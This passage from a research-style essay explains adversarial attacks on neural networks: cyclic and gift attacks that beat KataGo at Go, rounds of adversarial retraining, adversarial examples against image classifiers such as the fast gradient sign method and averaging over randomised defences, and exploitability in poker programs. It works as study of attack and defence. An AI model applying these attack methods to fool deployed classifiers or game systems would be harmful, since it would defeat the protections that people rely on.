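These experiments suggest that a network with a serious blind spot can learn to judge an unusual position well if it practises that position enough. However, Wu knew in advance which position to train on and could spend a week on it. A program facing the cyclic attack would have to train on the current board before every move, and its own estimate would not show that anything was wrong. The practice games might reveal the capture if they started late enough in the attack, but it is unknown whether a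 few minutes of training would be enough.

### KataGo's retraining

KataGo's developers took the slower route of changing the main training run. From mid-December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo's public training site lists more than 95 million games since November 2020, or about a third of a million a week on average, so 0.08% is roughly 270 games a week. Online players later found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and the developers raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

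Two copies of KataGo rarely attack each other's rings, but starting their games in the middle of an attack gets around this. When the capture is only a few moves away, the search can find it, and one copy takes the other's ring, contradicting the network's estimate. On the scale from −1 to 1, an estimate of 0.9 gives a squared error of 3.61 if the game is lost, compared with 0.01 if it is won. Training on the lost game therefore changes the network's estimate of that position much more than training on an ordinary game would.

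The retraining worked against the attack it targeted. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original cyclic adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search, and in all 50 games with 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the same adversary, this time against the retrained networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as many as its original training took, it won 188 of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when KataGo had 100,000 visits. This extra training used more computation for each percentage point of win rate than the first attack had, so the retraining had made KataGo harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, after much more retraining, an attack could require too much computation to carry out.

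Tseng and colleagues tested that hope on networks with more than twice as much of this training. Against the December 2023 network, the original adversary no longer won any games, but a newly adapted one won up to 92% of its games. Its additional training used 8% as much computation as the defence. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and the gift attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues responded with an adversary that builds larger, longer rings, and it still won more than half its games against the May 2024 network at a very high search setting.

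### How the gift attack works

The gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, came from an adversary that started its training from an early version of the cyclic adversary. The researchers started there to encourage the new adversary to explore. Training it took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The mechanism needs only three points in a row along the edge of a group belonging to KataGo, which plays White. The middle point has a White stone, and the other two are empty.

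1. White adds a stone on the left, so that two connected White stones share one last liberty on the right.
2. Black plays on the right and captures both.
3. White would now like to play in the middle and capture the single Black stone. That would leave one White stone in the middle and two empty points, which is exactly the position before White's first move.

The superko rule, which bans repeating an earlier board position, forbids the third move. White has to play elsewhere first, which gives Black time to make the second eye that saves its dead group.

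If White can make a threat elsewhere that Black must answer, the board changes and White may then recapture. So when Pelrine copied the attack, he played very solidly to leave KataGo as few threats as possible, and he prepared three places where it might offer him stones.

KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks any move the rule currently forbids. But when KataGo offers the stones, the recapture is still two moves away, so the input doesn't mark it. The gift is also usually harmless. In the game described earlier, it became dangerous only after move 263, when Black made an eye for its group at the top of the board. Because the shape appears many times in training without bad consequences, the network gets little signal to connect it with a rule that almost never matters.

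### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Each defence had worked against the attack it trained on, so Tseng and colleagues tried to keep training against new attacks until none were left. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

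During its turn to train, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. That share is more than 200 times the initial share of ring positions in KataGo's official retraining. The researchers chose a larger share because they were willing to give up some ordinary strength for safety, and because playing against an adversary teaches less per game than starting from a carefully chosen position. However, this method doesn't need a Go expert to write the positions.

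Every version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against. With 256 visits, it quickly reached a win rate above 95%. But it rarely reached 100%, even against an opponent that was generally terrible at Go, and it remained vulnerable when it searched very little.

Each version of KataGo could generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and each adversary could beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. KataGo could still defend against the old attacks because its training data included games from every previous round. The adversary trained for so much longer in each round that its old games dropped out of its data, yet its latest method still worked against the older versions. Some adversaries in the middle rounds did poorly against the versions they were trained to beat, and KataGo might have seemed safe if the experiment had stopped there. The final adversary beat those versions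 too, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training.

*Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on these games, describes three attacks on the final network. The last adversary in the sequence builds a diamond of four stones and lets KataGo form a ring around it. In one game, the adversary completed the diamond at move 39, KataGo completed the ring at move 80, and the adversary finished encircling the ring at move 193. KataGo then lost the ring.

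The researchers trained the other two adversaries separately to test whether the defence would hold against an opponent that hadn't taken part in the nine rounds. The atari and gift adversaries started from the same early version, which had not yet learned to attack rings, but the atari adversary still ended up attacking one. It encourages KataGo to build its ring from pairs of stones with a gap between them, which is normally an efficient and secure shape. Then it threatens to cut the pairs apart. Each time KataGo connects them, the ring loses another liberty. This adversary won 13% of its games even when it played without search.

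The stalling adversary opens by passing several times, and nobody fully understands why. When KataGo plays White, it could pass in reply and win immediately, because White gets compensation for moving second, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Changing that setting defeats the adversary. The researchers expect they would have found a different successful adversary if they had trained with the other setting.

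The nine rounds made high-search KataGo harder to attack. Against 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary did against the original KataGo. Against 4,096 visits, it was still losing nearly every game when it stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days. The stalling adversary won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary, by contrast, had become effective against high search soon after it could beat low search. Only the last adversary in the sequence, which had trained through all nine rounds, remained effective at very high search.

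### The costs of attack and defence

Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, even though the atari adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the network it attacked.

The figures differ because the 5% compares the attack with all the computation that went into the final KataGo, including learning to play Go, while the factor of 18 compares only the computation used for attack and defence during the nine rounds. Finding an attack takes much more computation than training KataGo to beat it once it has been found.

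That still doesn't favour the defender. Suppose the blind spot has N variants that need separate training, and each takes 18 units of effort to attack and 1 to defend against. A defender who wants to cover them all must find every attack and then train against it, which takes 19N units. An attacker needs only 18 units to find one that the defender missed. With 100 variants, the defender needs 1,900 units and is still exposed if there is a 101st. If others find and publish the attacks, as happened with KataGo, the defender needs only 100 units, but it will have lost some games first.

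Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less computation, so that a defender can train against many more of them. One such method attacks the network's internal numbers directly, without producing a whole game. They also suggest finding ways to learn more from each attack. This would reduce the number of variants that need separate training, so it comes closer to fixing the weakness.

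### Why training on one ring does not cover the next

The successful attacks on retrained networks differ mainly in the size of the ring, its position and the shape of the group inside it. A human defender would hardly notice most of these differences and would find all the attacks about equally easy to stop. KataGo evidently learned something about each variant without learning what they have in common.

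In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives an example of the kind of shortcut that may be responsible. Go players distinguish real eyes from false ones, which don't protect a group because the opponent can force its owner to fill them in. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four diagonal points around it. The rule works because the stones around such an eye are usually not all connected. If the group forms a ring, they can be connected the long way round, so two eyes that look false may be real and the group may live. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon. It confuses people too at first, but they usually understand it once it's explained.

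Wu thinks a network has to train on many more examples. The outcome of a fight between surrounded groups depends on how many liberties each group has, which ones they share, the sizes of their eyes, and how many groups are involved. Eight such factors with three possible values each would give 6,561 combinations. At 270 games a week, KataGo would take about 24 weeks to encounter each combination once, even if the games covered them evenly.

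KataGo handles an enormous variety of ordinary fights, most of which it has never seen before, so a network doesn't need to train on every combination. Yet, puzzlingly, little of this skill carries over to rings. Self-play produces plenty of ordinary fights in every combination but few rings, and a network can reduce its training error on those few by learning their particular shapes.

A successful attack shows that at least one gap remains, but not how much of the blind spot is left, because an adversary that finds one winning variant doesn't need to look for others. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it once misjudged. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all such positions. Both can be true because an adversary needs only the positions that KataGo still misjudges.

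### Populations and diverse teams

Both research teams mention population training, including policy-space response oracles, as a possible remedy. Tseng and colleagues also mention DeepNash, a program that approximates equilibrium play in the board game Stratego. They think such methods might find the cyclic attack automatically and remove the weakness through training, but they haven't tried these methods.

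A population of players could help discover these attacks, because an exploiter rewarded only for beating the main player can benefit from trying strange positions that seem to be losing. But the exploiter would need enough training time. The original cyclic adversary took more than 2,000 GPU-days, a sequence of easier opponents and a patch that blocked the simpler pass attack. A league that stopped training its exploiters early would probably never find the cyclic attack.

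Retraining must also teach the player to handle new attacks, not just find them. The nine rounds already resemble a small league, with a main player, a dedicated exploiter and a record of past games. They produced one ring attack after another, and KataGo still didn't learn to handle the next. More exploiters would add variety, which might eventually be enough, but the experiment doesn't show how many it would take.

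A diverse team uses several players during play, in the simplest case by drawing one member at random before each game. The original cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Ignoring differences in search, it would win an average of 35.6% of its games against a team of all three, far fewer than against KataGo alone.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from the team being less predictable. All three programs misjudge rings, and human players have beaten each program by attacking rings, so an adversary trained against the whole team would probably learn to do the same.

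A team can repair a blind spot only if at least one member judges the position correctly and the team acts on that judgment. Letting the most confident member decide would make things worse, because KataGo is over 99% confident when it is wrong. A majority vote fails if most members share the error. The team could follow its most pessimistic member, but an opponent might then get it to defend groups that were never in danger.

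Different versions of a program have somewhat different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that the attack on their strongest KataGo network also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack that beat the earliest version didn't work well on the later two. Adding the earliest version to a team would therefore bring some variety, but it is a much weaker player.

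Changing the architecture may help more. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that the hybrid network mentioned earlier also defends better against the cyclic adversary than a purely convolutional one. The comparison used an existing adversary, so it doesn't show how well the hybrid would defend against one trained to beat it.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's public training run was still going in 2026, and in April it added a large new network from outside contributors. KataGo's site lists this network as the strongest with a reliable rating. The ratings come from about two million games between KataGo networks. The site uses a variety of opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of these networks trained to attack rings, so a high rating is poor evidence that a network can defend a ring.

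KataGo has since released networks built on transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, uses them. Its announcement, *Transformers are here*, promises much stronger analysis at about the same speed and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no measurements and doesn't mention rings.

A limited search found no test of cyclic attacks on these new transformer networks. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was vulnerable, but it was much weaker and had never trained on ring positions from KataGo's collection. Replaying the original attack would not show whether the new networks are vulnerable, since even KataGo's convolutional networks had learned to beat it by 2023. A better test would be to train a new adversary against the transformer networks and measure how much computation it needed.

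## Image classifiers and small changes to the input

An image classifier is a network that takes a picture and scores each possible label, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that an attacker can make such a network choose a wrong label by changing the picture so slightly that people can hardly see the difference. The paper called the altered pictures adversarial examples and described the errors as blind spots.

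To find an adversarial example, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f give the picture x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, but an approximate method found a nearly invisible change for every picture tested. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

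Random changes do much less harm than changes chosen to cause errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Adversarial examples made for one network also fool others to some extent, even networks trained on different pictures. In one test with two small networks, examples made for the first fooled the second 6.6% of the time, and examples made for the second fooled the first 20.3% of the time. Random noise somewhat larger than the adversarial changes fooled neither network.

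### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and labels a picture "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose also that a picture of a cat scores 0.5.

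The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers each of the others by 0.1. One such change moves the score by only 0.001, but all of them push it the same way:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0

If the attacker reverses all these signs to push towards "dog", the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5. In general, the shift is the size of the change to each input times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. A photograph can have more than 100,000 inputs, so with weights of this size, changing each input by a thousandth would be enough.

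Random noise is much less harmful because its effects mostly cancel out. If the attacker picked the direction of each change at random, the typical shift would be √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03, which is far too little to turn 0.5 negative.

Deep networks aren't linear, but researchers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method changes every input by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the network's error:

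change = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the error of a network with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y, and ∇ₓ J measures how that error changes with each pixel. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one deep network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a similar network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered photographs.

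The success of such a crude method supports the explanation, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against its strict form. A picture and its altered version lay in different linear pieces of the network, and the network's response changed slope more often along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. Small changes can still add up even when the slope changes. The linear calculation also does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can use in this way.

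### Features that mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that the network has learned patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two possible labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

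It is robust if it still does so after the most damaging change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature is "non-robust" if it helps predict the correct label but small changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards only how well a feature predicts the label, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

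To test this, the researchers gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a new label at random and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. To a person, many of the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as clear photographs of dogs labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with their correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

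The new labels might have matched some of the visible content by chance. In a second version, the researchers therefore changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labeled a cat. Anything the network learned from the visible animal would now lower its test score, but it still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

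This would explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second collection. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by attacks made for the original network.

Non-robust features can't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't use such features and don't transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also disputes the name "features", arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from real features alone.

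The patterns may also be more meaningful to people than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), researchers averaged the changes computed for several networks and found shapes that people can recognise, including a frog.

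These objections concern what the patterns are and how many attacks use them. The 43.7% is still good evidence that at least some attacks exploit something useful. A classifier of this kind differs a little from KataGo, which seems to lack a description of rings that leads to the right conclusion. The classifier represents a signal that works well until someone tampers with it, and gives too little weight to what people would look at.

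### Whether a classifier has a strategy to predict

A classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so an attacker with a copy can predict its labels perfectly. As in Go, this predictability does no harm if the labels are right. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and an attacker gains nothing by predicting that the classifier will label it correctly. The usual adversarial example therefore exploits a blind spot, an image that the classifier mislabels.

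Strategy matters when a classifier can't be right everywhere and its designer has to choose where it will make errors. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with points on a line. Half the points are blue and lie at 0. The rest are red, half of them at −1 and half at 1. The attacker may move each point by up to 1.

One classifier labels everything left of −1/2 red and the rest blue. Another labels everything right of 1/2 red and the rest blue. Each mislabels a quarter of the points without an attack and all of them under attack, because the attacker can move the blue points into the red region and the red points out of it.

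If a coin toss decides which of these two rules the classifier uses, the attacker no longer knows which way to move the blue points. He fools it on half of them and on all of the red ones, so its error falls from 1 to 3/4. If he always moved the blue points to the right, the classifier could always use the left-hand rule and reduce its error to 1/2, so he should also toss a coin to decide which way to move them.

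The example is a guessing game like rock-paper-scissors only because it is limited to two classifiers. A third classifier that called everything blue would be wrong half the time with or without an attack, which is better than the coin toss does under attack. Meunier and colleagues note that if the classes are far enough apart, some classifier without randomness is optimal.

They also prove that a version of the minimax theorem holds for this game when both sides may randomise, so at least an approximate equilibrium always exists.

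In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues study an attacker who is penalized slightly for changing pictures, for instance because each change risks detection. They prove that this game has no equilibrium without randomness. The attacker's best reply changes only pictures near the border between two labels. These changes affect which label is more common there, so the classifier should move the border, and the old attack is then no longer the best. By the same argument, training against one attack always leaves a different attack that works better against the retrained classifier.

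The proof assumes that any picture could have either label, even if one is very unlikely. This is reasonable for blurred or ambiguous pictures, but it excludes the case that matters most here, where a person can see what the altered picture shows.

### How much randomising helps

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks. They trained the first on attacks against it, a method called adversarial training, and the second on pictures that fool the first. For each picture, the mixture uses the first network with 80% probability and the second with 20%. They tested the mixture on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

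| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 42% |
| Mixture of two networks | 80% | 55% |

A simple calculation suggests that 55% is too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as robust as the single one in the table, which came from the same type of training, it gets 42% of the pictures right. Even if the second network made no mistakes at all, the mixture's average accuracy would be

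0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 1 = 53.6%

The attack used in the test was therefore probably not the strongest one available, and the real gain is smaller than 13 points. Meunier and colleagues report a gain of only slightly over one percentage point from their mixtures at the same attack size. Training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took twelve times as long.

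Randomizing a classifier hides only the particular draw from an attacker, and one change to the picture may work against nearly every draw. Suppose the linear classifier from earlier adds 0.1 or −0.1 at random to each input before classifying the picture. The noise typically moves the score by about 0.03, while the attack moves it by 1.0, so the classifier still gives the wrong answer almost every time.

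Noise can make it hard to work out which changes to a picture would cause a deep network to misclassify it. An attacker can overcome this by running the classifier many times on the same picture and averaging the results, a method called Expectation over Transformation that Anish Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. Averaging 200 runs reduces the random error in the attacker's calculation by a factor of about 14.

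In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) used this method on a defence that adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with a second network. Its developers had reported 69.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. When the attack averaged 200 runs at each step, accuracy fell to 33.7%. The original test had also averaged over the noise but used a rougher approximation of the cleaning process, so better averaging may explain only part of the drop.

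### Extra computation while classifying

Croce and colleagues re-tested that defence and eight others. All nine use extra computation on each picture, either to clean it before the network labels it or to adjust the network itself. The table lists five of them, tested on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

| What the defence does | Computation compared with the network alone | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy in the re-test | Network alone |
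|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the network's first answer | 8 times | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Pushes the picture towards all labels' errors at once | 46 times | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Adds noise and cleans the picture | 176 times | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Restores structure typical of natural pictures | 407 times | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Makes two altered copies of the picture agree | 518 times | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |

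Four of the nine defences made a fairly robust network easier to fool. The others gave small improvements or started from a network with almost no resistance. Five of the nine ended up well below 50%.

Many of the original tests used an attacker who didn't know about the defence. Their designers made adversarial examples for the undefended network and then tested them on the defended version. A standard set of attacks also returned the unaltered picture whenever it failed to fool the network, so some of the test pictures contained no attack.

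The first defence in the table shows why extra computation can fail to help. It alters the picture to make the network more confident in its own answer, which almost never changes that answer. Similarly, averaging many of KataGo's evaluations doesn't help if they are all wrong about the same ring.

More recent work, much of it on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, has not settled the matter. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) still describes existing test-time defences as vulnerable to attacks designed around them. *ATAC* (2025) tests its own defence against two attacks that have full access to its workings. But *Beyond False Stability* (2026) follows the common practice of attacking CLIP alone and assumes that the attacker doesn't know which defence is in use. Its results may hold in that situation but don't show how much a best response to the defence would achieve.

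Some newer defences need much less computation. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) combines the network's responses to slightly shifted copies of a picture and reports a substantial gain even at the setting that uses the least computation. Adapting the network during use also exposes the adaptation process to attack. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) develops such attacks, which can target individual pictures.

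### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarial training remains the main defence that changes the network itself. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced a network's error rate on their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, because most random changes barely affect the network's score.

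*VanillaBench* (2026) compares more recent robust networks with ordinary ones. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Collection | Largest change per colour value | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 27–64% | 82–94% |
| ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | 4/255 | 26–64% | 50–84% |

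The best networks on CIFAR-10 do better than this range. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% for a network from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places what appears to be the same network fifth in that ranking, so the top score is probably somewhat higher. But an attacker who can change each colour value by about 3% still fools the best classifiers on roughly a quarter or more of these small pictures.

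Robust classifiers also tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures. When *VanillaBench* compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same design, the robust ones scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower. The features explanation predicts this loss of accuracy. Suppose the visible shape gives the right label for 85% of pictures and a faint pattern gives it for 95%. A classifier that relies on the pattern gets 95% right normally and none once an attacker can reverse the pattern, while one that relies on the shape gets 85% right in both cases. The loss isn't inevitable, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it.

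These scores apply only to one type and size of change. *Auto-ART* reports that testing several types exposes failures that a single test misses. Similarly, training KataGo against one ring attack still left it vulnerable to others.

### People with little time

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people make similar errors. They made adversarial pictures that fool many networks, and adapted those networks to resemble the first stage of human vision. When people had limited time to classify the pictures, the changes influenced their answers.

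People who can look for as long as they like usually have no trouble with adversarial examples, because attackers keep the changes small enough that people should still classify the image correctly. The first stage of human vision may share some of the networks' weakness, which later stages then correct. But a short look also gives people less information, so a small change may affect their answers without causing the mistake a network makes.

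If later stages correct the error, they probably add something that the first stage lacks. A person can look at a doubtful part again or check whether the legs and head belong to the same animal. Most of the defences that Croce and colleagues tested still depended on the original network's output, or on another network that the attacker could also fool. KataGo's search can overcome its network's errors by playing out moves until a capture reveals them, but a photograph has no later moves that could reveal a classifier's error.

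## Poker programs, where both weaknesses can be measured

Unlike image classification, poker has rules that determine the exact payoff of every finished hand, so a program can compute a strategy from them without learning from examples. Researchers can also measure how much of the program's exploitability comes from choosing badly among its options and how much comes from misreading its cards or the opponent's bets. These measurements date from 2009 to 2017 and don't describe today's strongest programs.

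The programs play heads-up Texas hold'em, the two-player form of the game. One player first puts a fixed amount, called the big blind, into the pot, and the other puts in half as much. Each player then receives two private cards. Five shared cards appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each stage. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the better hand wins. Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their remaining chips.

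### Why a poker player has to mix

Suppose the pot holds one chip and one player may make a final bet of one chip. Her hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless, and her opponent doesn't know which it is. She always bets an unbeatable hand and sometimes bluffs with a worthless one.

| How often she bluffs with a worthless hand | Opponent's best reply | Her average winnings, in chips |
|---|---|---|
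| Never | Always fold | 0.5 |
| Half the time | Calling and folding do equally well | 0.75 |
| Always | Always call | 0.5 |

If she never bluffs, her bets reveal her strong hands and win nothing extra. If she always bluffs, her opponent calls and takes her chip half the time. Either habit costs her a quarter of a chip per hand, although she knows exactly what every outcome pays. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action in poker depends on how often the player takes it.

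### Merging hands and bets

Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 decision points and no-limit hold'em about 10^161. For years both were too large to solve, so programmers solved a smaller version of each, called an abstraction, and used the solution in the real game.

An abstraction groups similar hands. For example, it might group a flush (five cards of one suit) whose highest card is a king with one whose highest card is a queen. It also keeps only a few bet sizes. If the opponent bets $101 and the nearest size in the abstraction is $100, the program responds as if the bet were $100.

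These groups are a representation, like the one inside KataGo's network, except that people choose the groups, or the rule a computer uses to form them, before solving begins. The program has to play every hand in a group the same way, so it misjudges some of them whenever they need different play. Rounding bets causes a similar mistake. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a program that treats a bet of five chips as a bet of four and so miscounts the chips in the pot.

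### Two parts of exploitability

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) gives two reasons a precomputed poker strategy may be far from optimal. The solver may not have run long enough, or the game may have been too large to solve without simplifying it.

A short calculation separates the two. If the players swap seats after every hand, the value of the game is zero, and a strategy's exploitability is simply what a best response wins from it on average. Let B be that amount in the real game. Let b be the amount a best response would win if the opponent also had to use the merged hands and the listed bet sizes. Then

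exploitability = b + (B − b)

The first term, b, is the solving error, and B − b is the grouping error. Neither can be negative, because an unrestricted opponent can always copy a restricted one.

The solving error is close to strategic predictability, since the program has the correct payoffs for the simplified game but chooses its actions with the wrong frequencies. The usual solver, counterfactual regret minimization, applies a no-regret rule at every decision point, so this error approaches zero as the solver runs. The grouping error is a blind spot that running the solver longer doesn't fix, because the program still can't play two merged hands differently.

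*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) tracks the exploitability of two strategies over billions of rounds of solving. Exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. During the rise, the grouping error must have grown by more than the solving error shrank. The researchers compare this to overfitting, in which a system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on other data.

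### Exact measurements in limit hold'em

Finding a best response in limit hold'em by visiting all of its roughly 9 × 10^17 states would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson and colleagues instead worked through the public states, which consist of the bets and shared cards an onlooker could see. At each one, their method handles all 1,326 possible private hands together and reuses most of the calculation. With further shortcuts, the computation took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

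Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 mbb per hand. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb per hand.

Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had exploitabilities between 135 and 422 mbb. The least exploitable lost by about 3 mbb to a program with an exploitability of 300 mbb. PULPO, which never randomised, had an exploitability of 399 mbb but won the event that rewarded taking the most from the other entrants.

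*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) compares several programs from the University of Alberta. The last column of the table shows how much each program lost to Cepheus, which is listed last.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
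| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus, 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

The 2009 program was the most exploitable in the table but lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed much finer groups but gave no guarantee about exploitability. Cepheus plays almost perfectly without looking for weaknesses in its opponent, so it wins only a small part of what a best response would win.

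Cepheus merges only hands that are strategically identical, such as those that differ by swapping hearts and spades throughout, which leaves about 1.4 × 10^13 decision points. This grouping loses no information, so it adds no error, and running the solver longer could remove nearly all the exploitability. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers and needed about 11 terabytes of disk space.

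The remaining 0.986 mbb is too small for a person to detect. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about five big blinds, so over that lifetime the average would still be uncertain by

1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds, or 1 mbb

The factor 1.64 corresponds to 95% confidence. Even a perfect opponent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

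### When finer groups make play worse

Waugh and colleagues found that making the groups finer, without removing them entirely, can make a strategy more exploitable. They used Leduc poker, the six-card game mentioned earlier, in which each player has one private card (a jack, queen or king) and both share another. The game is small enough to measure every strategy's exploitability exactly. They solved it many times, varying what each player could distinguish. In every version except the full view, a player learned only whether the shared card matched her own. Exploitability here is in thousandths of a small bet.

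| What the player distinguishes | What the opponent distinguishes during solving | Player's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| King from other private cards | The same | 272 |
| All three private cards | The same | 360 |
| Everything | All three private cards | 491 |
| No private cards | Everything | 219 |

Letting both players tell a jack from a queen made the solution worse. Even more surprisingly, in the last two rows, a player with full information who trained against a limited opponent ended up more than twice as exploitable as one who couldn't distinguish her private cards but trained against an opponent with full information.

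Bet sizes had a similar effect. In a no-limit version where players could only bet all their chips, exploitability was 238. Adding a pot-sized bet raised it to 373, but with four bet sizes it fell to 94.

Part of an example from the same paper shows how this happens. A player chooses between A and B, and her opponent chooses between c and d. The table gives her winnings.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
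| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the simplified game leaves out d and allows her only B. She plays B and wins at least 5. If the designers then add A, the solver switches to it, because A wins 8 against c. But a real opponent answers with d, and she wins nothing. Adding A let her exploit a weakness that only the simplified opponent had.

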